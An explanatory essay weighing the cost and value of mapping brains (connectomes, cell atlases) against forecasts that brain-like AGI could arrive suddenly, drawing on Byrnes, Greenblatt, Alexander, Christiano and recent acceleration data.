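In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was useless to ask for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the activity of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close in a project called MICrONS. They recorded about 76,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same region into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to ruin several slices. Five microscopes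 then imaged the tissue for six months, producing 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of data. The volume contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, but people have proofread only some of its neurons.

The complete maps are of much smaller brains. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes the FlyWire project's map of 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in a female fruit fly. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, it covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even though AI did much of the tracing.

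### What a mouse brain would cost

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS sample. The research charity Wellcome estimates in *Scaling up connectomics* that proofreading a whole mouse brain could take about 100,000 person-years with existing technology. If each neuron took as much work as in the male fly, it would take about 18,000 person-years. Wellcome's estimate implies that a mouse neuron takes over five times as much work as a fly neuron, which is plausible because many mouse neurons have much longer branches.

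*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's figures into a budget. Imaging would cost $300 million, aligning the images and tracing the neurons $800 million, and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. The proofreading figure may be too low, since the same budget gives $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 billion to $30 billion in total. Storing all the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

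Payne leads E11 Bio, a nonprofit that wants to replace most of the proofreading with barcodes. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of protein tags, which serves as its barcode. Eighteen tags, each present or absent, allow 2^18 = 262,144 combinations. The researchers swell the tissue until the neurons' fine branches are visible under a light microscope, then stain and image the tags a few at a time. When a branch seems to break off near another, matching barcodes indicate that both probably belong to the same neuron.

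Marblestone, whose organisation Convergent Research helped set up E11 Bio, told Patel that such methods could cut the cost of a mouse connectome from several billion dollars to the low tens of millions. In IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, he and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million to map, in five years, the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. These animals have very different social lives, so comparing their brains might show which reward circuits produce which social instincts.

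That works out at $30 million per mouse brain, which would require an enormous fall in cost. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, whereas a $30 million budget allows only 43 cents per neuron.

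Proofreading is the main obstacle. If a person-year costs $100,000, $30 million buys 300 person-years, even if none of it is spent on microscopes. The barcodes and better software would therefore have to eliminate more than 99.7 percent of the proofreading Wellcome expects. In a test on mouse hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. If that reduced proofreading eightfold, 12,500 person-years would remain, at a cost of $1.25 billion. The test also covered only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. A cost of tens of millions of dollars is therefore still a target, and reaching it would take much better barcodes and software than those in the test.

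Other methods may also reduce the cost. AZoLifeSciences' *RNA Barcoding Technique Reveals Neural Connections at Synapse Level* (2026) describes Connectome-seq, which identifies connections by sequencing RNA barcodes instead of tracing branches through images. Researchers have used it to find previously unknown direct connections between cell types.

A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so mapping one would cost tens of billions of dollars even at the price Marblestone hopes for. He doubts that anyone needs a map of every neuron in it. He would rather map a whole mouse brain, the brains of several other mammals and only the Steering Subsystem of a human, and he thinks this could be done for hundreds of millions to low billions of dollars.

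### What wiring has allowed people to predict

Payne cites two simulations of the fly brain as early results of connectomics. In the first, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the visual system that detects motion. They took the connections from a connectome, which didn't show how strong each connection was or how quickly each neuron responded. They estimated these values by training the simulated network to detect motion in videos while keeping its wiring fixed. The activity of its neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which the researchers hadn't used in training.

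In the second, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, and didn't train the model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. The model treats each connection as exciting or inhibiting the next neuron based on the chemical the first neuron probably releases. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some further predictions by using light to switch on neurons in living flies.

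These results are impressive for models that leave out so much, but they concern largely innate circuits, and neither model learns from experience. Lappalainen and colleagues also had to know what their circuit was for, and nobody can define the function of most cortical areas precisely enough to train a model on it. So the two models are better evidence that a map could reveal how reflexes and rewards work than that it could reveal how the cortex learns.

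Bae and colleagues report that neurons with similar responses in the mouse cortex tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across layers and visual areas. A rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together would produce this pattern, but so might other rules.

Copying from neuroscience can also help AI directly. Marblestone mentions work by Joel Dapello, who didn't need a connectome to improve some of an ordinary image-recognition network's results. He placed a model of the brain's first visual area in front of the network.

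### What a map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where neurons touch but not most of the molecules involved. Jain and Lichtman point out that the effect of a signal depends on the receiving neuron's receptors and on the channels in its membrane. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can change how an entire circuit behaves without visibly changing its structure. E11 Bio's optical method can add some of this information because light leaves the tissue intact for researchers to stain again for other molecules. Even then, Marblestone says, the map wouldn't directly show how strong each connection is.

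A map also shows connections at only one moment, so it doesn't reveal the rule that changes them. To find that rule, researchers have to alter the activity of living neurons and measure how their connections change, as in the stimulation experiment that O'Reilly relies on.

Patel's more basic objection is that a connectome may not reveal the brain's learning algorithm, because it is like the weights of a language model. Researchers can read every weight in a language model, yet they still can't fully explain why it is intelligent. They know its architecture and learning rule only because people built it.

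Marblestone concedes that it wouldn't if researchers started with no theory. But he thinks they can use a map to choose between theories, because each theory predicts something about the wiring. For example, they could check whether the prefrontal cortex connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas, or count how many kinds of reward signal there are. Following an argument by Konrad Kording and Timothy Lillicrap, he wants to describe the brain as an engineer would describe an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rule and training signals. He doesn't expect anyone to explain every circuit a brain has learned.

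This approach works only if the right theory is among the candidates. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki doubts that it is. He thinks concepts borrowed from psychology and AI may not fit the brain at all, and that researchers should start with the brain and develop new concepts from there. Marblestone would fund both approaches, though he guesses that the borrowed concepts will more or less work.

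Researchers often cite the worm *C. elegans* to warn against expecting too much from a wiring map. The wiring of its 302 neurons was published in 1986, as part of a plan to explain how genes build a nervous system and how that system produces behaviour. Forty years later, Jain and Lichtman say, nobody has linked the genes, the nervous system and the behaviour. They blame the complexity that builds up as evolution adds one accidental improvement to another, and they doubt that people can untangle it by hand.

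The worm shows that a complete wiring diagram isn't enough to explain an animal. This is a weaker objection to copying the human learning algorithm, because engineers could copy it without explaining everything a person does. But if neuromodulators and other details missing from the wiring diagram matter this much in an animal with 302 neurons, engineers can't assume they are optional in a larger brain.

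Jain and Lichtman propose a more rigorous test of understanding a circuit, which is to simulate it and predict the effects of changing it. They expect AI to estimate the missing values from recordings of neural activity. A good enough simulation could in principle learn as efficiently as the original brain even if nobody knew why. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that such emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for intellectual work.

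### Separating innate connections from learned ones

Even with a perfect map of one adult mouse brain, researchers would still have to work out which connections the genome specified and which came from experience. Comparing several animals can help.

Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the strong connections in their fly largely agreed with those in an earlier partial map of another fly. The main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, were much more variable. One would expect this if most of the fly's wiring is innate but genes don't specify the wiring of its learning centre in detail.

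Comparing the male and female maps shows a different kind of variation. Most sensory and motor neurons are the same in both sexes, and the differences are concentrated in areas that help decide what to do. Fewer than 5 percent of neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ in form from the female's, but 12 percent are wired differently. Many of the differing neurons use genes known to determine sex, so much of this variation is probably innate. Evolution can apparently give two animals different reactions to the same sight or smell by changing a small part of the brain. Marblestone and Payne hope to find similarly small differences between the mouse and the vole.

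Comparisons between individuals can still be misleading. Animals may share a connection because they all learned the same thing, and genetically identical flies can differ because of chance events during growth. Mapping animals at different ages helps with the first problem, since a connection that is present before an animal has seen or done anything can't come from experience. (It could still come from spontaneous activity, such as the waves that cross the retina before birth.) Researchers could identify the effects of learning more directly by mapping genetically similar animals raised in different environments, much as Wood and colleagues raised chicks in different virtual worlds. They would need several animals per group to average out chance differences, so this is practical only if maps become cheap.

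### Why not just read the genome?

A genome contains nearly all of the evolved prior and almost nothing that the animal learned. Sequencing one now costs hundreds of dollars. The genome therefore looks much better to copy from than the brain.

Rewards and learning rates are hard to read from DNA because it specifies proteins and controls when cells make them, with no separate entry for a reward or a learning rate. Calculating what a stretch of DNA does to the brain would require predicting which proteins it affects, how those proteins change a cell, and how that cell influences its neighbours. It would then require following these effects through tens of billions of cells and years of growth, and an early mistake could make every later prediction wrong.

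Even a prior of a few megabytes can be extremely hard to read, because the genome mixes the brain's instructions with those for everything else. People share many genes with yeast, as Marblestone notes, because much of any genome deals with keeping a cell alive. Researchers can change a gene and observe the effect on an animal, but this is slow, and many genes affect several organs.

### Watching the brain assemble itself

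Researchers can observe development instead of predicting it from DNA. They can measure which genes are active in thousands of individual cells, repeat this at several ages, and combine the results into a cell atlas.

MRC LMB's *Fly cell atlas reveals hidden rules of brain development* describes an atlas of more than 450,000 cells from the fly's nerve cord, sampled at four stages as the adult nervous system formed. Each stem cell produces a family of neurons in a fixed order. The researchers found that 17 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, form a code for when each neuron was born. Changing one of these factors altered the shape of neurons and the genes they used, so the factors help create the differences between neurons rather than just marking them. All the families in the nerve cord use the same code, and it extends to the central brain. *A High-Resolution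 Atlas of the Brain* likewise finds that the genetic identity of an adult fly's neurons overwhelmingly reflects their family and birth order.

The next step is to link cell identity to wiring, since Marblestone thinks that surface proteins determine which types of neuron connect in innate circuits. The nerve-cord atlas matches its cells to a connectome of the same structure. With enough such data, researchers could look for rules that use the molecules neurons carry to predict which types connect.

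Wiring rules for cell types are far shorter than a list of connections between neurons. The male fly has 11,710 cell types, so a table recording whether each type connects to each type needs 137 million yes-or-no entries, or 17 megabytes. The same table for its 166,700 individual neurons would need 3.5 gigabytes. If surface proteins explain most of the entries, the rules could be much shorter, and engineers could use them without simulating proteins.

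This approach is well suited to the Steering Subsystem, which has the greatest variety of neuron types, as Chen and Macosko point out. In the cortex, it could reveal the initial layout and the developmental schedule, including when each area becomes easier or harder to change. It wouldn't directly reveal the learning rule, although knowing which molecules are present at a synapse would narrow the possibilities. The detailed results come from flies, and researchers don't yet know how well such rules predict wiring in mammals.

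### A hundred thousand papers

Byrnes thinks engineers may need very little of this new data. He expects that once people understand the main principle behind human intelligence, they will find about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers that describe the brain in great detail. If an early brain-like system lacks a useful trick, its designers can look it up in those papers.

This works only if the missing details are in the papers and the designers recognise them. There is some historical support for the second condition. Temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from errors in its own predictions of reward, was already an AI method when neuroscientists realised that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way. Patel observes that most links between the fields since the 1950s have come from AI researchers finding something that works and someone then noticing it in the brain.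 Neuroscience has sometimes influenced AI too. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program as partly a digital version of hippocampal replay, the brain's way of rehearsing past experience.

The first condition is more doubtful. Marblestone says that researchers don't know some of the most basic facts about how brain areas connect, and that finding them one custom experiment at a time takes far too long. If he is right, some of what engineers would want to look up isn't in any paper. Byrnes could reply that such details matter mainly for social instincts and other things that AGI doesn't need. He thinks the cortex is the crucial part, and that AI researchers already know about most of the other useful components.

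Copying the brain's algorithm may not bring gradual progress, even though evolution works gradually. Natural selection keeps changes that help immediately, so each part of the algorithm was probably useful when it first appeared. But one of Byrnes's readers points out that engineers may copy the parts in a different order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Engineers could avoid this by copying simpler brains first, if they knew which animals had the earlier versions of the algorithm.

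The value of a brain map therefore depends on which part of the prior matters most. If the brain's advantage comes mainly from its rewards, as Marblestone suspects, a map should be very useful, because reward circuits are mostly innate and a map can show much of their structure. If the advantage comes from the cortex's learning rule, experiments on living neurons are likely to reveal more. Marblestone, summarising Byrnes's view, says the main reason to map the Steering Subsystem is to learn how to give AI good motives, since a capable system might need only a few of the subsystem's rewards.

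The mapping may also come too late to influence the first AGI. Wellcome suggests that mapping a whole mouse brain would take 10 to 15 years, while Payne predicted in late 2024 that it could take five. Marblestone accepts that a connectome would make little difference if AI transforms the world within a few years. He guesses that this transformation is closer to ten years away, and thinks having useful maps by then would take "a really big push".

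## Whether costly priors make a sudden breakthrough less likely

Byrnes expects cheap, brain-like AGI to arrive suddenly. The need to develop a prior first could make that less likely, because mapping brains, searching for learning algorithms and pretraining networks all take money, computation or years of work. His forecast is specific enough to show where these requirements would matter.

### Byrnes's forecast

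In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that language models will never become AGI. He thinks someone will instead discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm like the one he believes the cortex runs. "Foom" is slang for a very fast jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes expects:

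- Training from random weights on about one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU), with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022.
- Between 0 and 30 person-years of research from the first impressive results to superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step.
- At most about two years between the new approach seeming irrelevant to AGI and superintelligence. A single training run might cover the whole distance.
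- An arrival date that nobody knows, but probably 5 to 25 years after 2025.

His reference point for 2022 is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so his own figure is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten Nvidia H100 chips at top speed could do that much computation in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he expects. A gaming card running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need six years. That is roughly ten times the "many months" he suggests, which is a small discrepancy for a guess like this.

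Byrnes expects little research to separate an impressive brain-like system from a superintelligent one because the system wouldn't learn by imitating people. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to build up its abilities as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far beyond. Byrnes thinks anything that could keep a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from being impressive at all. Once it was impressive, its developers could add neurons, run it faster and merge what many copies had learned.

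### What the forecast assumes about priors

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends most on there being few evolved priors. If people owe their sample efficiency to hundreds of separately tuned rewards, schedules and wiring rules, an early system might have only some of them, and finding the rest could take far longer. Byrnes answers that few of these details matter for AGI and that engineers can look up the ones that do in existing neuroscience papers.

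The compute estimate also assumes that developers can write the prior into the source code. A learning rule or a reward function may add little compute to a training run, but a prior that comes from pretraining adds a lot. Developers would have to do that pretraining only once, though, because they can copy the weights.

Byrnes's forecast depends on the important part of the prior being short, but that part could still be very hard to discover. He points out that after decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists still have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do. The gains from speed, size and copying don't depend on evolved priors.

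### A gaming card or a data centre?

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, the June 2026 LessWrong post that drew Byrnes's reply about driving, argues that no major undiscovered algorithm is needed to explain why people learn from so little data. It lists known factors that together look sufficient: evolved priors, years of earlier experience, the brain's size, and planning with a learned model of the world.

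One of its examples is EfficientZero V2, a program that learns how an Atari game works and uses that knowledge to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 games was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1. But it beat the benchmark in only 15 of the games. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a human. The post attributes such failures largely to missing priors about what is worth exploring.

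EfficientZero V2 needs little data partly because it does a lot of computation for each step of real play. According to the post, most other ways of closing the gap will probably have the same drawback, so training an AGI is unlikely to fit within three orders of magnitude of what the best consumer GPU can do.

Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, not on its sample efficiency. He also doubts that imagined experience explains much of the human advantage. Someone replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it.

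Everything the brain does to learn from little data, including imagination and replay, counts toward its total computation, which Cotra estimates at 10^24 FLOP over 32 years. A gaming card running at 10^14 FLOP/s for a year performs 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The post's minimum is three orders of magnitude more, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only about three times Cotra's lifetime figure. Byrnes's guess is one-fiftieth of Cotra's figure. Much of the disagreement could be about how fast the brain computes, which has little to do with priors.

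The post's minimum is also less than a hundredth of the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026. If AGI requires roughly that much computing power, nobody will train it at home, but a company could still do so suddenly. The post concludes that governments could still control AGI by controlling access to large amounts of computing power. That holds only if the actual requirement is much higher than the minimum, which it could be.

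### Would a weaker version come first?

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people will have an inefficient version of a new algorithm before they have the efficient one, and will run it on a very large cluster. He expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also pointed out that language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain much of how they work, so an algorithm with a simple core may still take a long time to develop.

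Greenblatt also interprets AlphaZero's history differently. He estimates that each tenfold increase in its training computation raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured against the range of human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For future AI systems near the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement, which he puts at 5.5 standard deviations, would then take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. Better algorithms could replace some of that extra computation, but finding them would take time.

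He also expects developers to combine a brain-like learner with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier. Byrnes thinks imitation would hold the learner back, because someone who hears a confusing remark learns more by asking what it means than by reflexively repeating it. That may be true of a reflex, but it doesn't rule out using text in other ways, since children learn a great deal from what other people say without parroting it.

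### Between one lifetime and all of evolution

In another exchange under the essay, Cole Wyeth, a commenter sceptical of short forecasts, saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years if language models stall. Greenblatt answered that researchers can now afford many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime. He estimated a lifetime's computation at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of Cotra's figure. He put the price of that much computation at $200,000 in 2025, falling to about $30,000 in five years. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000 and the minimum in the June 2026 post about $2 million.

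Wyeth asked why the right figure should be near one lifetime rather than closer to evolution's total on a logarithmic scale. Greenblatt said both deserve some weight, but he gives evolution less because it "seems insanely inefficient". Wyeth replied that evolution also had far more data than one lifetime provides.

The choice matters a lot. The midpoint between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP on a logarithmic scale is about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 800,000 times the estimate for the largest training runs of 2026. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, training runs would take more than ten years to reach that midpoint, if anyone could pay for them.

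Greenblatt thought cheap lifetime-scale computing shouldn't by itself raise the probability of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent. If progress in language models fizzled out, he would put it at around 20 percent. Wyeth then said he wasn't sure they disagreed. But neither separated the computation needed to discover an algorithm from the computation needed to run it. A lifetime's computation is a reasonable guide to how much a brain-like learner needs to run, while evolution's total at most indicates how much it takes to discover one.

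### How many new paradigms?

Scott Alexander makes a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI needs something other than language models and asks how big the change has to be. He argues that AGI will probably still use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Prominent sceptics mostly object to steps more recent than deep learning.

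To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the probability of waiting more than t further years for the next one is

a / (a + t)

Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five.

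This argument is a good answer to people who think that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely far away. But it holds only if one advance is enough and the next big advance is the right one. If AGI needed three advances as big as the transformer, researchers pursued all three independently, and each had a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having them all by then would be 0.25^3, or 1.6 percent. So the number of priors engineers still have to find matters more than the wait for any one of them.

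Alexander also expects a new paradigm to continue from where language models stop, at about the same rate, which would mean no sudden jump. But he notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the hardware to train brain-sized models almost immediately. This hardware makes a jump more likely, because an algorithm that can use far more computation than its inventors needed to test it could improve a great deal in its first year.

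### The leap from chimpanzees

People who expect a sudden breakthrough often point to the small genetic difference between apes and humans. By analogy, developers who had built an AI about as capable as a chimpanzee might be one small change away from an AI about as capable as a human.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for general usefulness. Being better at technology, science or passing on knowledge barely helped a chimpanzee reproduce, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could go unused for millions of years. Once these abilities began to matter for survival, they improved quickly. AI companies select for usefulness all the time, so Christiano expects them to make easy improvements as they become available, which would make progress more continuous.

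This is a good reason not to infer the speed of AI progress from the history of apes. For sample efficiency, though, the same argument may be a reason to expect rapid improvement. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* notes that companies have had plenty of text and little commercial reason to make models learn from less of it. Sample efficiency in language models could therefore be like scientific ability in chimpanzees, which was easy to improve but had not been selected for. If so, it could improve quickly once data becomes scarce enough for companies to care.

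In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope gives a different reason to reject the comparison. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, very broad gain in capability, like the one humans seem to have made. Pope attributes that gain to culture, which let human capabilities grow at the speed of learning instead of the speed of genetic change. He thinks AI development won't repeat this, because training already stores what a network learns in its weights, and language models already learn from human culture.

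That argument is convincing about training but less so about what happens afterwards. Most language models' weights stay fixed once the models are in use, so what a model works out in one conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning disappears at death. A system that kept these lessons and shared them among millions of copies, as the merging of copies that Byrnes describes would do, might get some of the same sudden benefit.

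Byrnes uses chimpanzees mainly as evidence that the human algorithm is simple. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he rejects the idea that AGI will come from an automated search resembling evolution, so his argument doesn't depend on AI development following evolution's timetable.

### A cost that someone pays once

Once engineers find a prior, they can reuse it without repeating the search. The resources needed for the search therefore affect when a breakthrough happens and who can make it. How sudden the breakthrough is depends on how much of the benefit arrives before the search is complete.

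Suppose the brain's evolved priors reduce the data a learner needs by a factor of 1,000, and finding all of them takes 1,000 person-years of research, or about ten years for 100 researchers. These numbers are invented, but with them we can keep the total research effort fixed and change only how the reduction in data is divided among the priors.

If one principle provides the whole benefit, researchers see no improvement until someone finds it. They have roughly a 10 percent chance of finding it in any given year, and whoever does gets the full 1,000-fold improvement at once. A principle that was ten times as hard to find would take ten times as long on average, but the improvement would be just as sudden. This is close to Byrnes's forecast.

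Now suppose that there are 20 priors and that each helps on its own. Each takes 50 person-years to find and reduces the data needed by a factor of 1.41. Researchers find two a year, so the need for data halves every year for ten years, with no jump. If the same 20 priors work only together, nothing improves until the last one is in place:

| Research completed | Data saving if each prior helps separately | Data saving if they work only together |
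|---|---|---|
| 250 person-years | 5.6-fold | none |
| 500 person-years | 32-fold | none |
| 950 person-years | 710-fold | none |
| 1,000 person-years | 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* proposed a version of the gradual case, also with a made-up number of 20 innovations, in which someone who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was incredibly expensive to run or about as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a system missing essential parts wouldn't do anything language models can't already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly finished.

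Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years could be accurate even if progress is gradual, because he counts only from when a system becomes impressive. In that case, specialists who measured data efficiency would see ten years of steady progress, while everyone else might notice only the last year or two.

Forecasters would be worst off if the priors work only together, because they would see no sign that a long and expensive search was nearly over. The search could also take much longer than ten years, since researchers couldn't easily tell whether any part they had found was correct. But as the same reader pointed out, each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it first evolved, so an all-or-nothing design is unlikely. The reader conceded that even if every earlier step was slightly useful, one innovation could still provide most of the value, which would produce a jump after a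 period of slow progress.

Engineers could also obtain many priors at once by copying them from brains. A complete, well-understood brain map might provide in a few months what separate research projects would have taken decades to find, so progress could be very fast. It would be less of a surprise, though, because mapping a mammal's brain takes years and a large budget, so people would know the map was coming. If the map turned out to be harder to understand than to make, engineers would still obtain the priors one at a time.

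Human text is a different kind of shortcut. Language models have already absorbed some human priors from it over years of gradual scaling. If they now have 19 of the 20 priors, and the priors work only together, the last one would bring the entire benefit at once. If each prior helps separately, the last one would add only a factor of 1.41. Models still need many examples, which suggests that they lack something important, but we can't tell from this how many things are missing.

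If costly priors delay a breakthrough, they could even make it more sudden. By Greenblatt's figures, the price of computation falls by a factor of almost seven in five years, or about 44 in ten. If an algorithm took ten more years to find, the same budget would buy about 44 times as much training by then. But existing AI would also have had ten more years to improve, so the new algorithm would have to outperform better systems before it changed anything.

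### Faster progress without a new paradigm

Existing methods have been improving faster recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

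In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a speed-up in pretraining as well. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* uses OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict OpenAI code they had not seen in training. The models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI published the record in its post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where it also said that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

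A company can reduce error by using more data or computation, so lower error doesn't necessarily mean better sample efficiency. The result is better evidence about pace, since it shows that progress can speed up sharply inside a large company still training language models, apparently without anyone having found Byrnes's simple core.

It also shows how little comfort there is in the word "gradual". If research on the 20 separate priors went seven times faster, the ten years would shrink to about 17 months. Each step would still be small, but governments and most companies would experience the change as sudden. The average wait for a single hidden principle would shrink by the same factor. (METR's figure describes prediction error and not the speed of research, so this is only an illustration.)

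### The Riemann hypothesis

A common objection to Byrnes is that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 he answered by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. He added that the proof might still be simple, because many elegant proofs take a lot of work to discover.

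In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis. This strengthens Byrnes's example in one way, because in 2025 nobody knew whether a proof existed, and now we know that mathematicians missed one for 167 years. Whether it is an example of a *simple* idea staying hidden depends on the proof and how much mathematicians can shorten it. A long proof would be a better analogy for a prior with many parts.

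The proof is a bigger problem for Byrnes's view of who will make the discovery. He expected language models to remain helpful research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch, and doubted that they would find the next paradigm themselves. He also imagined a critic saying that the hypothesis would have been settled if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, and answered "Maybe! But not necessarily." Companies did spend billions on AI, and the hypothesis was settled. AI may also soon find an idea about learning that people have missed for decades.

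Learning algorithms are harder to search for than proofs in one respect. Mathematicians can check a proof by following its steps, but developers may have to train a new learning algorithm for weeks to find out whether it works well. Epoch AI tested models on a problem of this second kind, and they recovered at most 15 percent of the gain from a recent training method that humans had developed and the models hadn't seen. AI's success in mathematics therefore means a hidden principle will probably be found sooner, but how much sooner is uncertain.

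Byrnes says he isn't sure it matters to his argument whether people or language models find the new paradigm, since he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. That is fair with regard to the speed of the jump. But if finding the algorithm takes the best available AI and a lot of computation, a leading company is more likely to find it than a small group with a few graphics cards. The company could then train the new system on far more hardware than Byrnes's forecast requires.
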